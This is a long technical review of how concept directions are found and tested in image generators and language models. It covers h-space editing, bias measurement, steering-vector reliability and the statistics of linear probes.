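To find directions for named concepts, Haas and colleagues generated faces and used existing classifiers to score them for 40 attributes and for pose. For each attribute, they subtracted the average h-space activation of the lowest-scoring faces from that of the highest-scoring ones. A smile direction became stable after a few labelled examples, but the same method needed more than 200 when applied to the random noise from which generation starts.

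They then tested whether five of these directions also changed attributes they weren't meant to change. They edited 100 random faces along each direction, repeated this ten times, and measured the change in all five attributes using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. Only two of the directions, age and gender, changed their intended attribute more than the other four attributes. The glasses direction changed the glasses score by 0.32, but it changed the age score by 0.68 and the gender score by 0.66.

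The likely cause is that glasses and age go together in the training pictures. Haas and colleagues corrected for this by removing from each direction the part that overlaps with the others. For two directions, the formula is

*v*₁⊥₂ = *v*₁ − (*v*₁ · *v*₂ / ‖*v*₂‖²) *v*₂

After the correction, each direction changed its own attribute most. The glasses direction changed glasses by 0.38, age by 0.13 and gender by 0.07. However, its effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, almost as large as its effect on glasses. The method can also only remove overlaps that the analyst has thought of and has a direction for.

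Haas and colleagues used unsupervised methods, which need no labels, and found that several principal components of h-space corresponded to pose, gender, age and smiling. Random vectors of the same length barely changed the picture, and longer ones ruined it, so the components' effects were not simply due to disturbing the activations. To find smaller changes, they computed which directions most affected the model's noise prediction for a single face. Some of these directions opened or closed the eyes or raised the eyebrows, and they had similar effects on other faces.

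Both unsupervised methods gave less interpretable directions in models trained on churches and bedrooms than in models trained on faces. Haas and colleagues suspect that faces are easier because the training photographs are aligned, with the eyes and mouth always in about the same place. Most prompts produce images without such a consistent layout.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, trained a small network to produce a set of changes to h-space. A second network compared the pictures with and without a change and predicted which change had been made and how strongly. Changes that are easy to tell apart should correspond to distinct visible properties. On handwritten digits, the system at first met this objective by turning every digit into a fixed, meaningless pattern, and the researchers had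 to add a discriminator, as in a GAN, to prevent this.

After an unsupervised method finds a direction, someone has to look at the edited pictures and name the concept. An analyst who wants to test a particular concept may not find it among the directions.

### Letting Stable Diffusion supply its own examples

Text-to-image models offer another source of labels, because they can generate examples of almost any concept. Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, used this to find concept directions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To learn "female", they generated 1,000 pictures from a prompt such as "a photo of a woman". They then added noise to these pictures and had the model denoise them with the prompt "a photo of a person". They kept the model fixed and trained only a single vector, which was added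 to h-space at every denoising step. Training adjusted the vector to make the denoising as accurate as possible, so the vector came to supply the information missing from the prompt.

They tested the vectors on 36 professions, with 150 pictures of each. For every picture, they added either the male or the female vector, chosen at random with equal probability. They measured imbalance on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (every picture shows the same gender). The average fell from 0.68 to 0.17, which is like going from an 84–16 split to about 58–42. Perfectly random choices would give about 0.07 with 150 pictures, so the vectors did not always work. For "secretary", the imbalance fell only from 0.64 to 0.36, while UCE, an earlier method that corrects each profession separately, reached 0.10.

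The vectors did especially well on prompts such as "a portrait of a successful doctor", where the word "successful" makes the model more likely to draw men. They reduced the imbalance from 0.70 to 0.23, while UCE reduced it to 0.52. Li and colleagues had learned the vectors only from pictures of a "person", so this is good evidence that a concept direction in h-space can work on new prompts.

The researchers had more trouble with broader concepts. They struggled to learn a single vector for "safety", and including one for the abstract concept "hate" made the pictures noticeably worse. They settled on two vectors, one against sexual content and one against violent content. With these vectors, automatic detectors flagged 27 per cent of the pictures generated from 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate pictures, down from 41 per cent without them.

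They also found that subtracting a learned "sexual" vector worked less well than learning an "anti-sexual" vector directly. If the concept were a single straight line in h-space, both should have worked about equally well. The linearity that Kwon and colleagues reported may therefore not hold for every concept.

### Breaking a prompt into other concepts

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, looked for concepts in the text input instead of h-space. Stable Diffusion represents each token of a prompt as a vector called an embedding. Their method, Conceptor, tries to replace the embedding of a concept such as "president" with a weighted sum of embeddings of other words:

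*w*\* = α₁*w*₁ + α₂*w*₂ + … + αₙ*w*ₙ, with every α ≥ 0

For each concept, Conceptor starts from 100 pictures and trains a small network to assign a weight to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The network learns weights that help Stable Diffusion denoise the pictures when *w*\* is the prompt. Conceptor then keeps the 50 tokens with the largest weights.

The resulting list of words for "rapper" consists mostly of the names of famous rappers. The list for "secretary" includes "wife" and "girl", and the list for "opera singer" includes "obese". The list for the construction machine called a crane includes "stork". Lowering that word's weight changes the machine's structure, which suggests that the model mixes the two meanings of "crane".

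Chefer and colleagues tested Conceptor on 188 concepts by comparing pictures generated from *w*\* with those generated from the original prompt using the same random noise. On a CLIP similarity scale where identical pictures score 100, Conceptor averaged 86.2. The best method based on directions in the U-Net's activations averaged 83.0, and the researchers did not find its components coherent. When people chose which of three descriptions best captured a set of pictures, they picked Conceptor's in 70 per cent of 160 responses. Retraining Conceptor with different pictures and starting values left 72 to 80 per cent of the top ten words unchanged.

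Fifty words are a lot for a reader to take in, though. Limiting the list to ten words lowered similarity on a set of professions from 87.0 to 82.9. Weights can also be misleading, because a word's effect depends on the rest of the list. The word "link" on its own produces a video game character of that name, but in the list for "bridge" it adds a solid connection between the two sides.

Conceptor can also explain a single picture. It removes one word from the list, generates the picture again from the same noise and checks whether the two pictures are nearly identical according to CLIP. If they are, the word stays out. It repeats this until every remaining word makes a visible difference. For one picture of a snake, the only words left were "twisted" and "gecko".

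This is a causal test of *w*\*, not of the original prompt. When a user types "snake", the model receives the embedding for "snake", and it may not process that embedding as a twisted gecko even if the two prompts yield similar pictures. The result can also depend on the order in which words are removed. If either of two words could produce a feature on its own, the method removes whichever it tries first and attributes the feature to the other.

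### Testing hundreds of prompts

Zeng and colleagues designed SCALEX to compare many concepts without training anything for each one. It gives the model a prompt and records the h-space activation. Ordinary activations are noisy, so SCALEX uses an add-on that lets the model predict the finished picture in one pass, and records the activation from that pass.

To look for gender bias, they had ChatGPT generate ten prompts for each of ten professions and made a male and a female version of every prompt. They then measured how far each version's activation lay from that of the neutral prompt:

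Δ = *d*(female, neutral) − *d*(male, neutral)

Here *d* is the cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way. A positive Δ means the model's "doctor" is closer to "male doctor" than to "female doctor". To check whether Δ predicts what the model draws, the researchers generated pictures from the neutral prompts and had CLIP classify the people in them. The table covers half of the professions, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL.

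| Profession | Female pictures, SD 1.5 | Δ, SD 1.5 | Female pictures, SDXL | Δ, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 58% | −0.0003 | 60% | 0.0107 |
| Chef | 12% | 0.0138 | 3% | 0.0185 |
| Lawyer | 25% | 0.0145 | 10% | 0.0398 |
| Doctor | 45% | 0.0170 | 23% | 0.0371 |
| Pilot | 2% | 0.0470 | 0% | 0.0917 |

Across all ten professions, Δ tends to rise with the share of male pictures, with a rank correlation of about 0.83 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.78 for SDXL. But individual professions can be badly out of order. In both models, Δ is higher for doctors than for chefs, even though the models draw far more women as doctors than as chefs. Someone who relied on Δ alone would conclude that the models' bias is stronger for doctors.

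Some of the "neutral" prompts implied a gender. One describes a lawyer "at his desk" and another a teacher with "her students". The wording of the gendered prompts also matters, especially in SDXL, the larger model. Changing "a female doctor" to "a doctor who is a woman" gave results for the professions that correlated with the original ones at 0.86 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 0.66 in SDXL. With "Ms." and "Mr.", the correlations were 0.72 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.50 in SDXL.

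SCALEX can also look for associations that nobody thought to test. Zeng and colleagues ran it on 24,700 captions of food pictures and grouped the activations automatically. The only thing the pictures in one group shared was square plates, and another group contained rectangular plates. Adding the average activation of the square-plate group to new pictures gave them square plates.

### Which of these methods explain a picture?

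Most of these studies show that adding a vector changes a picture predictably. That makes the vector useful for editing, but like any steering result, it does not explain the unedited picture. Li and colleagues also attribute inappropriate pictures to concepts in h-space, but their experiments do not establish this. Adding a "female" vector can turn a male doctor into a female one regardless of why the model drew a man.

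SCALEX comes closer to an explanation because it examines activations that the prompt itself produces. An auditor can use it to learn that a model probably draws most pilots as men. But Δ is a correlation across prompts, so it does not show that the h-space activation caused a particular pilot to be a man. Δ also comes from a model with an add-on. Zeng and colleagues edited example pictures to check that the directions carry over to the ordinary model, but they did not repeat the distance measurements there.

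Haas and colleagues provided better evidence of causation by swapping the h-space activations of two pictures, which also swapped the gender shown in them. But swapping replaces all 32,768 numbers at every step, so it cannot isolate a single concept.

Conceptor is the only one of these methods designed to identify which named concepts produced a particular picture, but it does so for a substitute prompt. The removal test from the nursing example would be more direct. An analyst would regenerate a picture of a doctor from the same noise, removing its excess along the male direction at every denoising step. If the doctor stayed male, that direction was probably not the reason.

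### Models without a narrow layer

Many newer image generators replace the U-Net with a transformer, which has no narrow middle layer and therefore no h-space. Zeng and colleagues leave these diffusion transformers to future work.

*ELROND* (2026) tests directions in Flux Schnell, but in the encoded prompt that the transformer receives rather than in the transformer itself. It reports coherent directions for dog breeds, car styles and attributes of people. It also notes that, in general, some directions its method finds have no visible effect, and that changing one word's encoding can alter other things in the picture.

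Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, studied the vectors that specify what diffusion transformers should generate. For the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, these vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99. Two vectors of equal length that are this similar differ by at most about 14 per cent of their length, so the part that distinguishes a zebra from a teapot is small. It is also concentrated in few dimensions, and the researchers could remove up to two thirds of the dimensions, those with the smallest values, with little effect on the pictures. A direction learned from examples might work well here if it captures these small differences and not the large part that all categories share.

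Both studies concern the transformer's input. I found no study that learns a direction for a named concept in the transformer's own layers and tests its effect on the image, although one may exist.

### The missing TCAV score

I also found no study that reports a TCAV score for a generator's output. Kim and colleagues defined the score for a class, and Schnoor and colleagues still defined it that way in 2026. One reason, according to Chefer and colleagues, is that methods such as TCAV measure how a prediction shifts, and an image generator has no obvious prediction.

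An analyst could get around this by choosing a number to explain, such as a picture's CLIP score for "a photo of a man" minus its score for "a photo of a woman". She would learn a direction for a concept such as "wearing a white coat", generate several hundred images of doctors from different random noise, and compute how a tiny step along the direction changes the number for each image. The TCAV score would be the share of images for which the number rises.

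The main technical obstacle is memory, because the derivative has to pass back through every denoising step. Zhang and colleagues solved this problem for their own training by running the generation once and saving only the partly denoised picture at each step. They then went through the steps in reverse, recomputing each one and passing the derivative back through it, so the computer held only one step's calculations in memory at a time. This method roughly doubles the generation work but makes the derivative practical to compute.

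## What have concept directions shown inside language models?

Work on concept directions in language models usually starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model represents a concept as a direction in latent space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* explains that two stronger claims often come with it, that the direction is the same in every context and that the distance along it measures how strongly the concept is present.

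The idea of concept directions comes from word embeddings, older models that gave each word one fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the one for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". A modern language model computes new vectors for every context, so similar regularities need a new explanation. Park and colleagues proposed one, which Bigelow and colleagues summarise.

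In outline, the argument concerns the last step of the computation, where the model has an activation λ for the text so far and a fixed vector γ for every word in its vocabulary. The logit of a word is the dot product λ · γ, so

log-odds of "queen" over "king" = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

Suppose the text changes from being about a man to being about a woman, and nothing else changes. A model that has learned the statistics of its training text must raise the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "woman" over "man", and leave other log-odds unchanged, such as those of "king" over "man" or of an English word over its Russian translation. Each requirement is a linear equation that limits how λ can move. With enough of these equations, λ can move only along a single line, so every change from male to female moves it in the same direction, whatever else the text is about.

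The argument is exact only for the last activation, because later layers process earlier activations non-linearly. It also assumes that a concept can change while everything else stays the same, which is easier to imagine for gender than for irony.

Bigelow and colleagues tested a related prediction. If steering adds a fixed amount to a concept's log-odds, its effect should add to the effect of examples in the prompt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers from a persona, such as a psychopath, while steering it along the persona's direction. A formula that added the two effects predicted the probability of a matching answer with a correlation of 0.98 at steering strengths not used to fit the formula.

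Effects that add in log-odds can cause sudden changes in behaviour. Adding 2 to the log-odds of an answer raises its probability from 27 to 73 per cent if the log-odds start at −1, but only from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent if they start at −6. The experiment is good evidence that one direction can work across many prompts, though it covers only a few concepts and only questions with fixed answers.

### Concepts that do not fit on a line

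Some concepts need more than one dimension. The days of the week form a cycle, and a line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends even though they are neighbours. A circle keeps all neighbours together but takes two dimensions. On the circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in almost the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday. Averaging all seven steps to find a "one day later" direction would give exactly zero, even if the model represented the order of the days perfectly.

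Other concepts may have a direction that depends on the subject. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used five pairs of contrasting prompts per concept and applied each pair to 100 questions. For some concepts, the five pairs gave similar directions for any one question, but the direction changed from one question to the next, so the average over all the questions fit individual questions poorly.

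Even a concept with a single true direction can be hard to isolate, because models seem to store many concepts in overlapping directions (superposition). Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) point out in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* that a direction learned from a limited set of examples may therefore pick up other things that tend to occur with the concept.

### Letting the classifier set the strength

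GCAV (Generation with Concept Activation Vectors) is the most direct transfer of CAVs to text generation. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7b and its chat version. For each concept, they typically ran about 100 pairs of contrasting prompts through the model and trained a logistic regression on the activations at each layer. The GCAV-Input variant uses all the prompts, while GCAV-Output uses only those whose responses showed or lacked the concept as intended.

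Many steering methods add the same multiple of a vector to every input. GCAV uses the smallest push that brings the classifier's estimate to a chosen target. The classifier estimates the probability that a response will be toxic from the score *w* · *a* + *b*, and a push of ε along the CAV adds ε‖*w*‖ to that score. To bring the probability down to *p*₀, the push must be

ε = (*s*₀ − *b* − *w* · *a*) / ‖*w*‖, where *s*₀ = log(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

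Suppose ‖*w*‖ is 2 and the target is a 10 per cent chance of toxicity, which corresponds to a score of about −2.2. A prompt with a score of 3 has a 95 per cent chance of toxicity, so GCAV applies a push of (−2.2 − 3) / 2 = −2.6. A prompt with a score of −3 is already below the target, so GCAV applies no push.

Zhang and colleagues compared GCAV with a prompt asking for the desired kind of text, with Arithmetic, which adjusts the output probabilities directly, and with ActAdd, which steers at a fixed strength. The table gives average toxicity (from 0 to 1) on 1,000 highly toxic prompts and the share of 1,000 negative film reviews that the model continued in a positive tone.

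| Method | Toxicity, chat model | Toxicity, base model | Positive reviews, chat model | Positive reviews, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.181 | 0.415 | – | – |
| Prompt | 0.191 | 0.445 | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| Arithmetic | 0.163 | 0.214 | 48.4% | 49.6% |
| ActAdd | 0.162 | 0.403 | 42.4% | 45.5% |
| GCAV-Input | 0.123 | 0.349 | 50.1% | 46.9% |
| GCAV-Output | 0.088 | 0.396 | 55.7% | 48.3% |

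GCAV-Output halved the chat model's toxicity but hardly changed the base model's. Arithmetic's low toxicity on the base model is misleading, because many of its responses were short and irrelevant, such as "What?". For film reviews, GCAV-Output did only slightly better than asking for a positive continuation.

The comparison with ActAdd does not show how much the adjustable strength contributes, since the two methods also learn their directions differently. The target probability is also only the classifier's estimate, and Sadeghi and Becker's experiments showed that the direction that best detects a concept is often not the one that best changes the output. A target of 10 per cent therefore does not mean that a tenth of the responses will be toxic.

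In some of the examples, the concept appears in the text where it makes little sense. When Zhang and colleagues steered the chat model towards sports and asked it how to make a bomb, it refused to explain how to make "a bomb or any other dangerous sports equipment".

### Measuring bias by comparing directions

*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan et al., 2025) introduces BiasLens, which uses CAVs to compare concepts. To test whether a model associates doctors with men, BiasLens learns directions for "doctor", "male" and "female". It learns each direction by contrasting sentences that contain the concept, written by GPT-4o, with random web text.

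BiasLens then takes a neutral sentence, such as "This is a description of the person", and steers it towards "doctor" at every layer until each layer's classifier is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the concept is present. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, converts the final activations with and without steering. The normalised difference between them is a vector *C* for "doctor". After repeating this for "male" and "female", BiasLens computes

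bias = | cos(*C*doctor, *C*male) − cos(*C*doctor, *C*female) |

If the two cosine similarities were 0.6 and 0.4, the bias score would be 0.2. Swapping them would also give 0.2 because the score is an absolute value, so the score alone does not show which gender the model associates with doctors.

Gao and colleagues compared BiasLens with six older measures of bias on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They report strong agreement, with rank correlations above 0.85, but only 4 of the 18 correlations are that high. On Llama, BiasLens agreed perfectly with one measure based on the model's outputs but had correlations of −0.94 and −0.71 with two others, which rank the model's biases in roughly the reverse order.

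The samples also seem to have been tiny, since all 12 correlations with output-based measures are values that a rank correlation over exactly six cases can take. With six cases, a correlation of at least 0.77, positive or negative, occurs by chance about one time in ten.

Steering may also bring in much more than the intended concept. In a case study on Gemma 2 2B, Gao and colleagues steered a sentence about a theatre towards "food". The share of active SAE items related to food rose from zero to 15 per cent, but the rest were unrelated. The example sentences are another risk, as they were for the nursing direction. If GPT-4o's examples are mostly about male doctors, BiasLens may report a bias that the tested model does not have.

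BiasLens may still be useful for finding associations worth checking. Gao and colleagues used it on simulated clinical cases to look for bias related to patients' insurance status, a type of bias for which an auditor may have no ready-made test set. But a similarity between two directions does not show that the model would treat an insured patient differently from an uninsured one. To find out, the auditor would have to change the insurance status in otherwise identical cases and compare the model's answers.

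### TCAV with a significance test

Glandorf and colleagues used a method closer to the original TCAV. They computed scores for a small classifier that takes the activations of larger models, chiefly the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and predicts how students watch lecture videos. GPT-5 labelled 6,000 moments in the videos for 15 concepts, such as a visible formula, a visible instructor or a change of slide.

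For each concept, the researchers learned a concept direction and a random direction. They then took the moments where the classifier predicted a peak in pausing or rewinding. Their TCAV score was the share of these moments where the prediction was more sensitive to the concept direction than to the random one. They repeated this 25 times with different training examples and applied TCAV's usual significance test, correcting for 150 comparisons (15 concepts × 10 sets of activations).

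Every concept had a significant score in at least one set of activations. Slide changes scored close to 1 in all the input activations. Formulas made a prediction of pausing more likely in the activations computed from the transcript but less likely in those computed from the slide text, a difference that a single score for "formula" would have hidden.

One concept that passed the significance test was the "semantic breakpoint", a moment where the speaker starts a new point. GPT-5's labels for it agreed with human labels no better than chance. The test can therefore show that a direction has a consistent effect on the classifier, but not that the direction represents the concept it is named after. The 25 runs also reused the same 6,000 moments, so they were not independent, and the test may have overstated the certainty of the results.

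The experiment does show that Qwen's activations contain information about many of these concepts in a form that a linear classifier can read.

### Why steering works for some concepts and not others

Averages like those for GCAV hide large differences between concepts and between inputs. Much of the research on these differences uses contrastive activation addition, a steering method that Rimsky and colleagues described in 2024. The analyst takes a question with two possible answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not, and records the activation for each. She then averages the differences over many questions:

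*v* = (1/*n*) Σ [ *a*(question, matching answer) − *a*(question, other answer) ]

This gives the same vector as the difference between the two group means, but the pairing also lets her check whether the individual differences are consistent.

Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that steering vectors were much less reliable than early demonstrations had suggested. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering, and even where the average effect was positive, some answers moved the wrong way. Vectors also often worked less well when the prompt changed. Success depended more on the dataset used to learn the vector than on the model.

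Steering can have a positive average effect even if it lowers the log-odds of the intended answer on many questions. If it raises them by 1 on 70 questions and lowers them by 0.5 on 30, the average effect is still +0.55. For an explanation, the 30 reversals matter as much as the average, because in those cases the concept seems to push the output in the opposite direction.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines why steering is unreliable in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets about behaviour and personality. Two properties of the training examples predicted larger effects and fewer reversals: how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction, and how closely the individual activation differences line up with their average. In the datasets where steering worked worst, many of these differences were nearly perpendicular to the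 steering vector meant to summarise them.

A small example shows why agreement matters. If two differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that average. If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), and the similarity is 0.32. The second average describes both of its differences poorly. It is also a third as long as the first, so adding it changes the model's activations less. The thesis did not rescale its vectors to a common length, so some of the apparent advantage of the easily steered behaviours may come from longer vectors.

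More examples of the same kind would probably not have helped much. For most datasets, a vector learned from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one learned from 500, so a vector can be estimated precisely and still steer badly. Changing the wording of the training prompts did not help much either. Seven kinds of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind tended to be hard to steer with the others.

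Bhattarai and Alhanai found the same two predictors in a wider test, with six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured separation with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (total variance with the concept + total variance without it)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the two groups. Across the six models, this signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with the effect of steering on questions that the researchers had not used to learn the vector. Agreement among the differences correlated almost as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82. The ratio's overall correlation was 0.76, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation in how well steering works. The correlation was still 0.74 after the researchers controlled for the dataset or the layer.

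They also built artificial activations from known directions to compare the learned direction with the true one. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the two matched, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This suggests that steering often fails because the learned direction misses the concept. But each artificial concept had a single true direction by design, so the experiment can't show whether every real concept has one.

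All these correlations come from multiple-choice questions. A vector that reliably changes "Yes" to "No" may not work as well in free text, and the researchers did not test whether the better-separated concepts could be steered without making the text less fluent.

### Unsteerable concepts or poor extraction?

Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful direction often exists but researchers fail to find the right settings. Many evaluations use one layer and one strength for every concept, although the best combination varies by concept. For each concept, they searched over all layers and nine strengths, running 50 trials per search, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 100. The range of settings that worked well was wide for some concepts and narrow for others.

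How well the activation differences agreed at the last token of the prompt could also predict which layers would work well. Limiting the search to the 15 layers with the most agreement reduced the number of trials needed to reach 95 per cent of the best score by about 40 per cent. That best score could still be poor, though. If the best setting for a concept scores 40 out of 100, a setting that scores 38 counts as a success.

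Searching did not solve the problem for every concept. The search took longer and ended with lower scores for concepts whose direction rotated from question to question. The correlation between rotation and the best score was −0.46, so rotation accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the best scores.

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) provide the strongest evidence for poor extraction in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. They used 512 concepts, including fears, moods and fields of expertise. To learn "fear of marriage", they asked the model for its thoughts on each of 400 general statements. In half of the prompts, they first told it to personify someone who is afraid of marriage.

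In Llama's chat format, each of these prompts ends with the same four tokens, which begin the assistant's turn: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. Earlier work used the closing marker for every concept. At each layer, the new method picks whichever of the four tokens draws most on the added instruction, as measured by the model's attention weights. The table gives the steering scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

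| Token used | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Expertise | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

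With the opening marker, fears and moods are about equally steerable, but with the closing marker, fears appear almost impossible to steer and moods appear easy. The choice of token also matters for simpler methods such as the plain difference of means, where choosing the token by attention raised the average from 42.1 to 74.4 per cent.

An instruction to be afraid of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", yet ordinary training gives both prompts the label 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues then used the amount of attention to the instruction as the label instead, which raised the average score from 78.2 to 94.8 per cent. On the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the new labels at first lowered the score from 83.0 to 72.5 per cent, and they did slightly better than ordinary labels only after the researchers tripled the training data.

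The researchers also developed a way to choose which layers to steer, but on the 8B model, steering nearly every layer worked best. The improvement on that model came from the choice of tokens and labels.

The researchers asked five questions per concept, tried several steering strengths on each, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer showed the concept. They counted a question as a success if any strength worked, so a score of 94.8 per cent does not mean that 94.8 per cent of concepts always responded to steering. If ten attempts each had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing by accident, at least one would pass 65 per cent of the time. This scoring rule probably inflates all the scores, but it does not explain the benefit of the new labels, because the old ones did no better when the researchers tried the same range of strengths.

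These results suggest that steering sometimes fails because the analyst recorded the wrong token, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that the model lacks a direction for the concept. The results are less helpful for explanation. An analyst who asks whether fear of marriage affects a model's answers could reach opposite conclusions from adjacent formatting tokens. Choosing the token by attention helps because it fixes that choice before anyone sees the steered answers, but the evaluation still uses whichever steering strength worked best. A stricter test would choose the settings on one set of questions, report the results on another, and run the same search on random directions.

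Better steering also doesn't show what the direction represents. The training prompts differed in whether they told the model to play a frightened character, so the direction may represent playing that role more than the fear itself. Steering with either kind of direction would make the model write about being afraid of marriage.

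## Does a direction still carry information in a space of thousands of dimensions?

Most of the directions described so far come from a few dozen to a few hundred labelled examples, while an activation in a model such as Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. With so few examples in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can find a direction that separates them however they are labelled, even if the labels were assigned by coin flip.

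### Sixty examples can't fail

A linear classifier scores an activation *a* as *w* · *a* + *b*, so in *d* dimensions it has *d* + 1 adjustable numbers. It separates *n* examples perfectly if it solves the *n* equations

*w* · *a*ᵢ + *b* = *y*ᵢ

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for examples with the concept and −1 for the rest. If *n* is at most *d* + 1 and the examples are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), these equations have a solution for every possible set of labels. A straight line can split three points on a sheet of paper in any way one likes. It can't do the same for four, because no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

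In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position. It can therefore reach 100 per cent training accuracy on sixty sentences with coin-flip labels, just as it would on sixty sentences about a real concept, so training accuracy is no evidence that a direction represents a concept.

The consequences for TCAV are worse, because a direction that separates its training examples perfectly can have any TCAV score from 0 to 1. Sixty equations leave about 4,000 numbers free, and someone could use them to set the concept sensitivity of about 4,000 inputs to any values. Ordinary fitting does not look for directions that produce a particular score, but in *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) deliberately altered CAVs for ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to push the sensitivities of chosen classes up or down. They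 present this as a worst case, not as something that happens by accident.

### Held-out examples and control tasks

The obvious remedy is to test the classifier on examples it was not trained on. With coin-flip labels, it should be right about half the time. On 100 held-out examples, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so 65 per cent accuracy would be hard to explain by luck.

Held-out accuracy can still be high for an uninteresting reason. Suppose the word "nurse" appears in both the training and the test sentences. A classifier with enough adjustable numbers can memorise a label for that word and get the test sentences right without detecting anything more general. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. The only way to do well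 on new sentences is to recognise the word and remember its label. They then compute

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 97 per cent on the real task and 92 per cent on the control, most of its success could come from memorisation. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. They also found that probes on one layer of ELMo, an older language model, were about as accurate as probes on a baseline of random representations, but much more selective.

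The right way to randomise a control depends on what the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict success on a task. Success rates differ between positions in the text, so a probe could do well just by inferring the position. In one of the controls, the researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes did better than their controls, by 0.284 on average in the Llama model and 0.263 in the Qwen model, so probes can evidently find real information in 4,096 dimensions.

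*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that in small models trained on artificial tasks, probes trained on the real labels reached accuracies of 94 to 100 per cent, while probes trained on shuffled labels never did noticeably better than the baseline.

However, low selectivity can mean that the activations are rich, not that the probe is too powerful. Control accuracy is supposed to measure the probe's capacity to memorise, on the assumption that only the probe can learn a random task. But when *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the control task on a model with random weights, control accuracy dropped substantially. Trained activations evidently make words easier to tell apart, and so make random labels easier to memorise.

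High selectivity does not prove that the activations encode the property, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that they do. A control with random labels does not rule out a consistent surface difference, such as longer sentences in the concept group. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a language model saw a benchmark during training, adds a second control for this, the best classifier one can build from surface differences alone. An analyst with a "polite" direction could do the same by checking how well sentence length and a list of words such as "please" separate her examples.

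### How far off is the estimated direction?

A classifier can pass all these checks and still have a normal that points well away from the true concept direction. The difference of means is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose the true means of the two groups lie a distance δ apart, and the activations in each group vary independently in every dimension with a standard deviation of 1. With *n* examples per group, each estimated mean has a variance of 1/*n* in each dimension, and the difference between the two has a variance of 2/*n*. Over *d* dimensions, the squared length of the error adds up to about 2*d*/*n*. The error is nearly perpendicular to the true direction, so by Pythagoras the estimated vector has a length of about √(δ² + 2*d*/*n*), and its cosine with the true direction is

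cos θ ≈ δ / √(δ² + 2*d*/*n*)

For δ = 5 and *d* = 4,096, this gives a cosine of 0.36 with 50 examples per group, which is an angle of almost 70 degrees. With 1,000 examples per group the cosine rises to 0.87, and reaching 0.9 takes about 1,400.

The classifier's accuracy does little to show that the estimated direction is far from the true one. The two groups are 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 standard deviations apart along the direction estimated with 50 examples, and a boundary halfway between them classifies about 82 per cent of new examples correctly. This is within the 80 to 95 per cent range that Nicolson and colleagues gave as usual for CAVs. The true direction would classify more than 99 per cent correctly, but the analyst doesn't have it for comparison.

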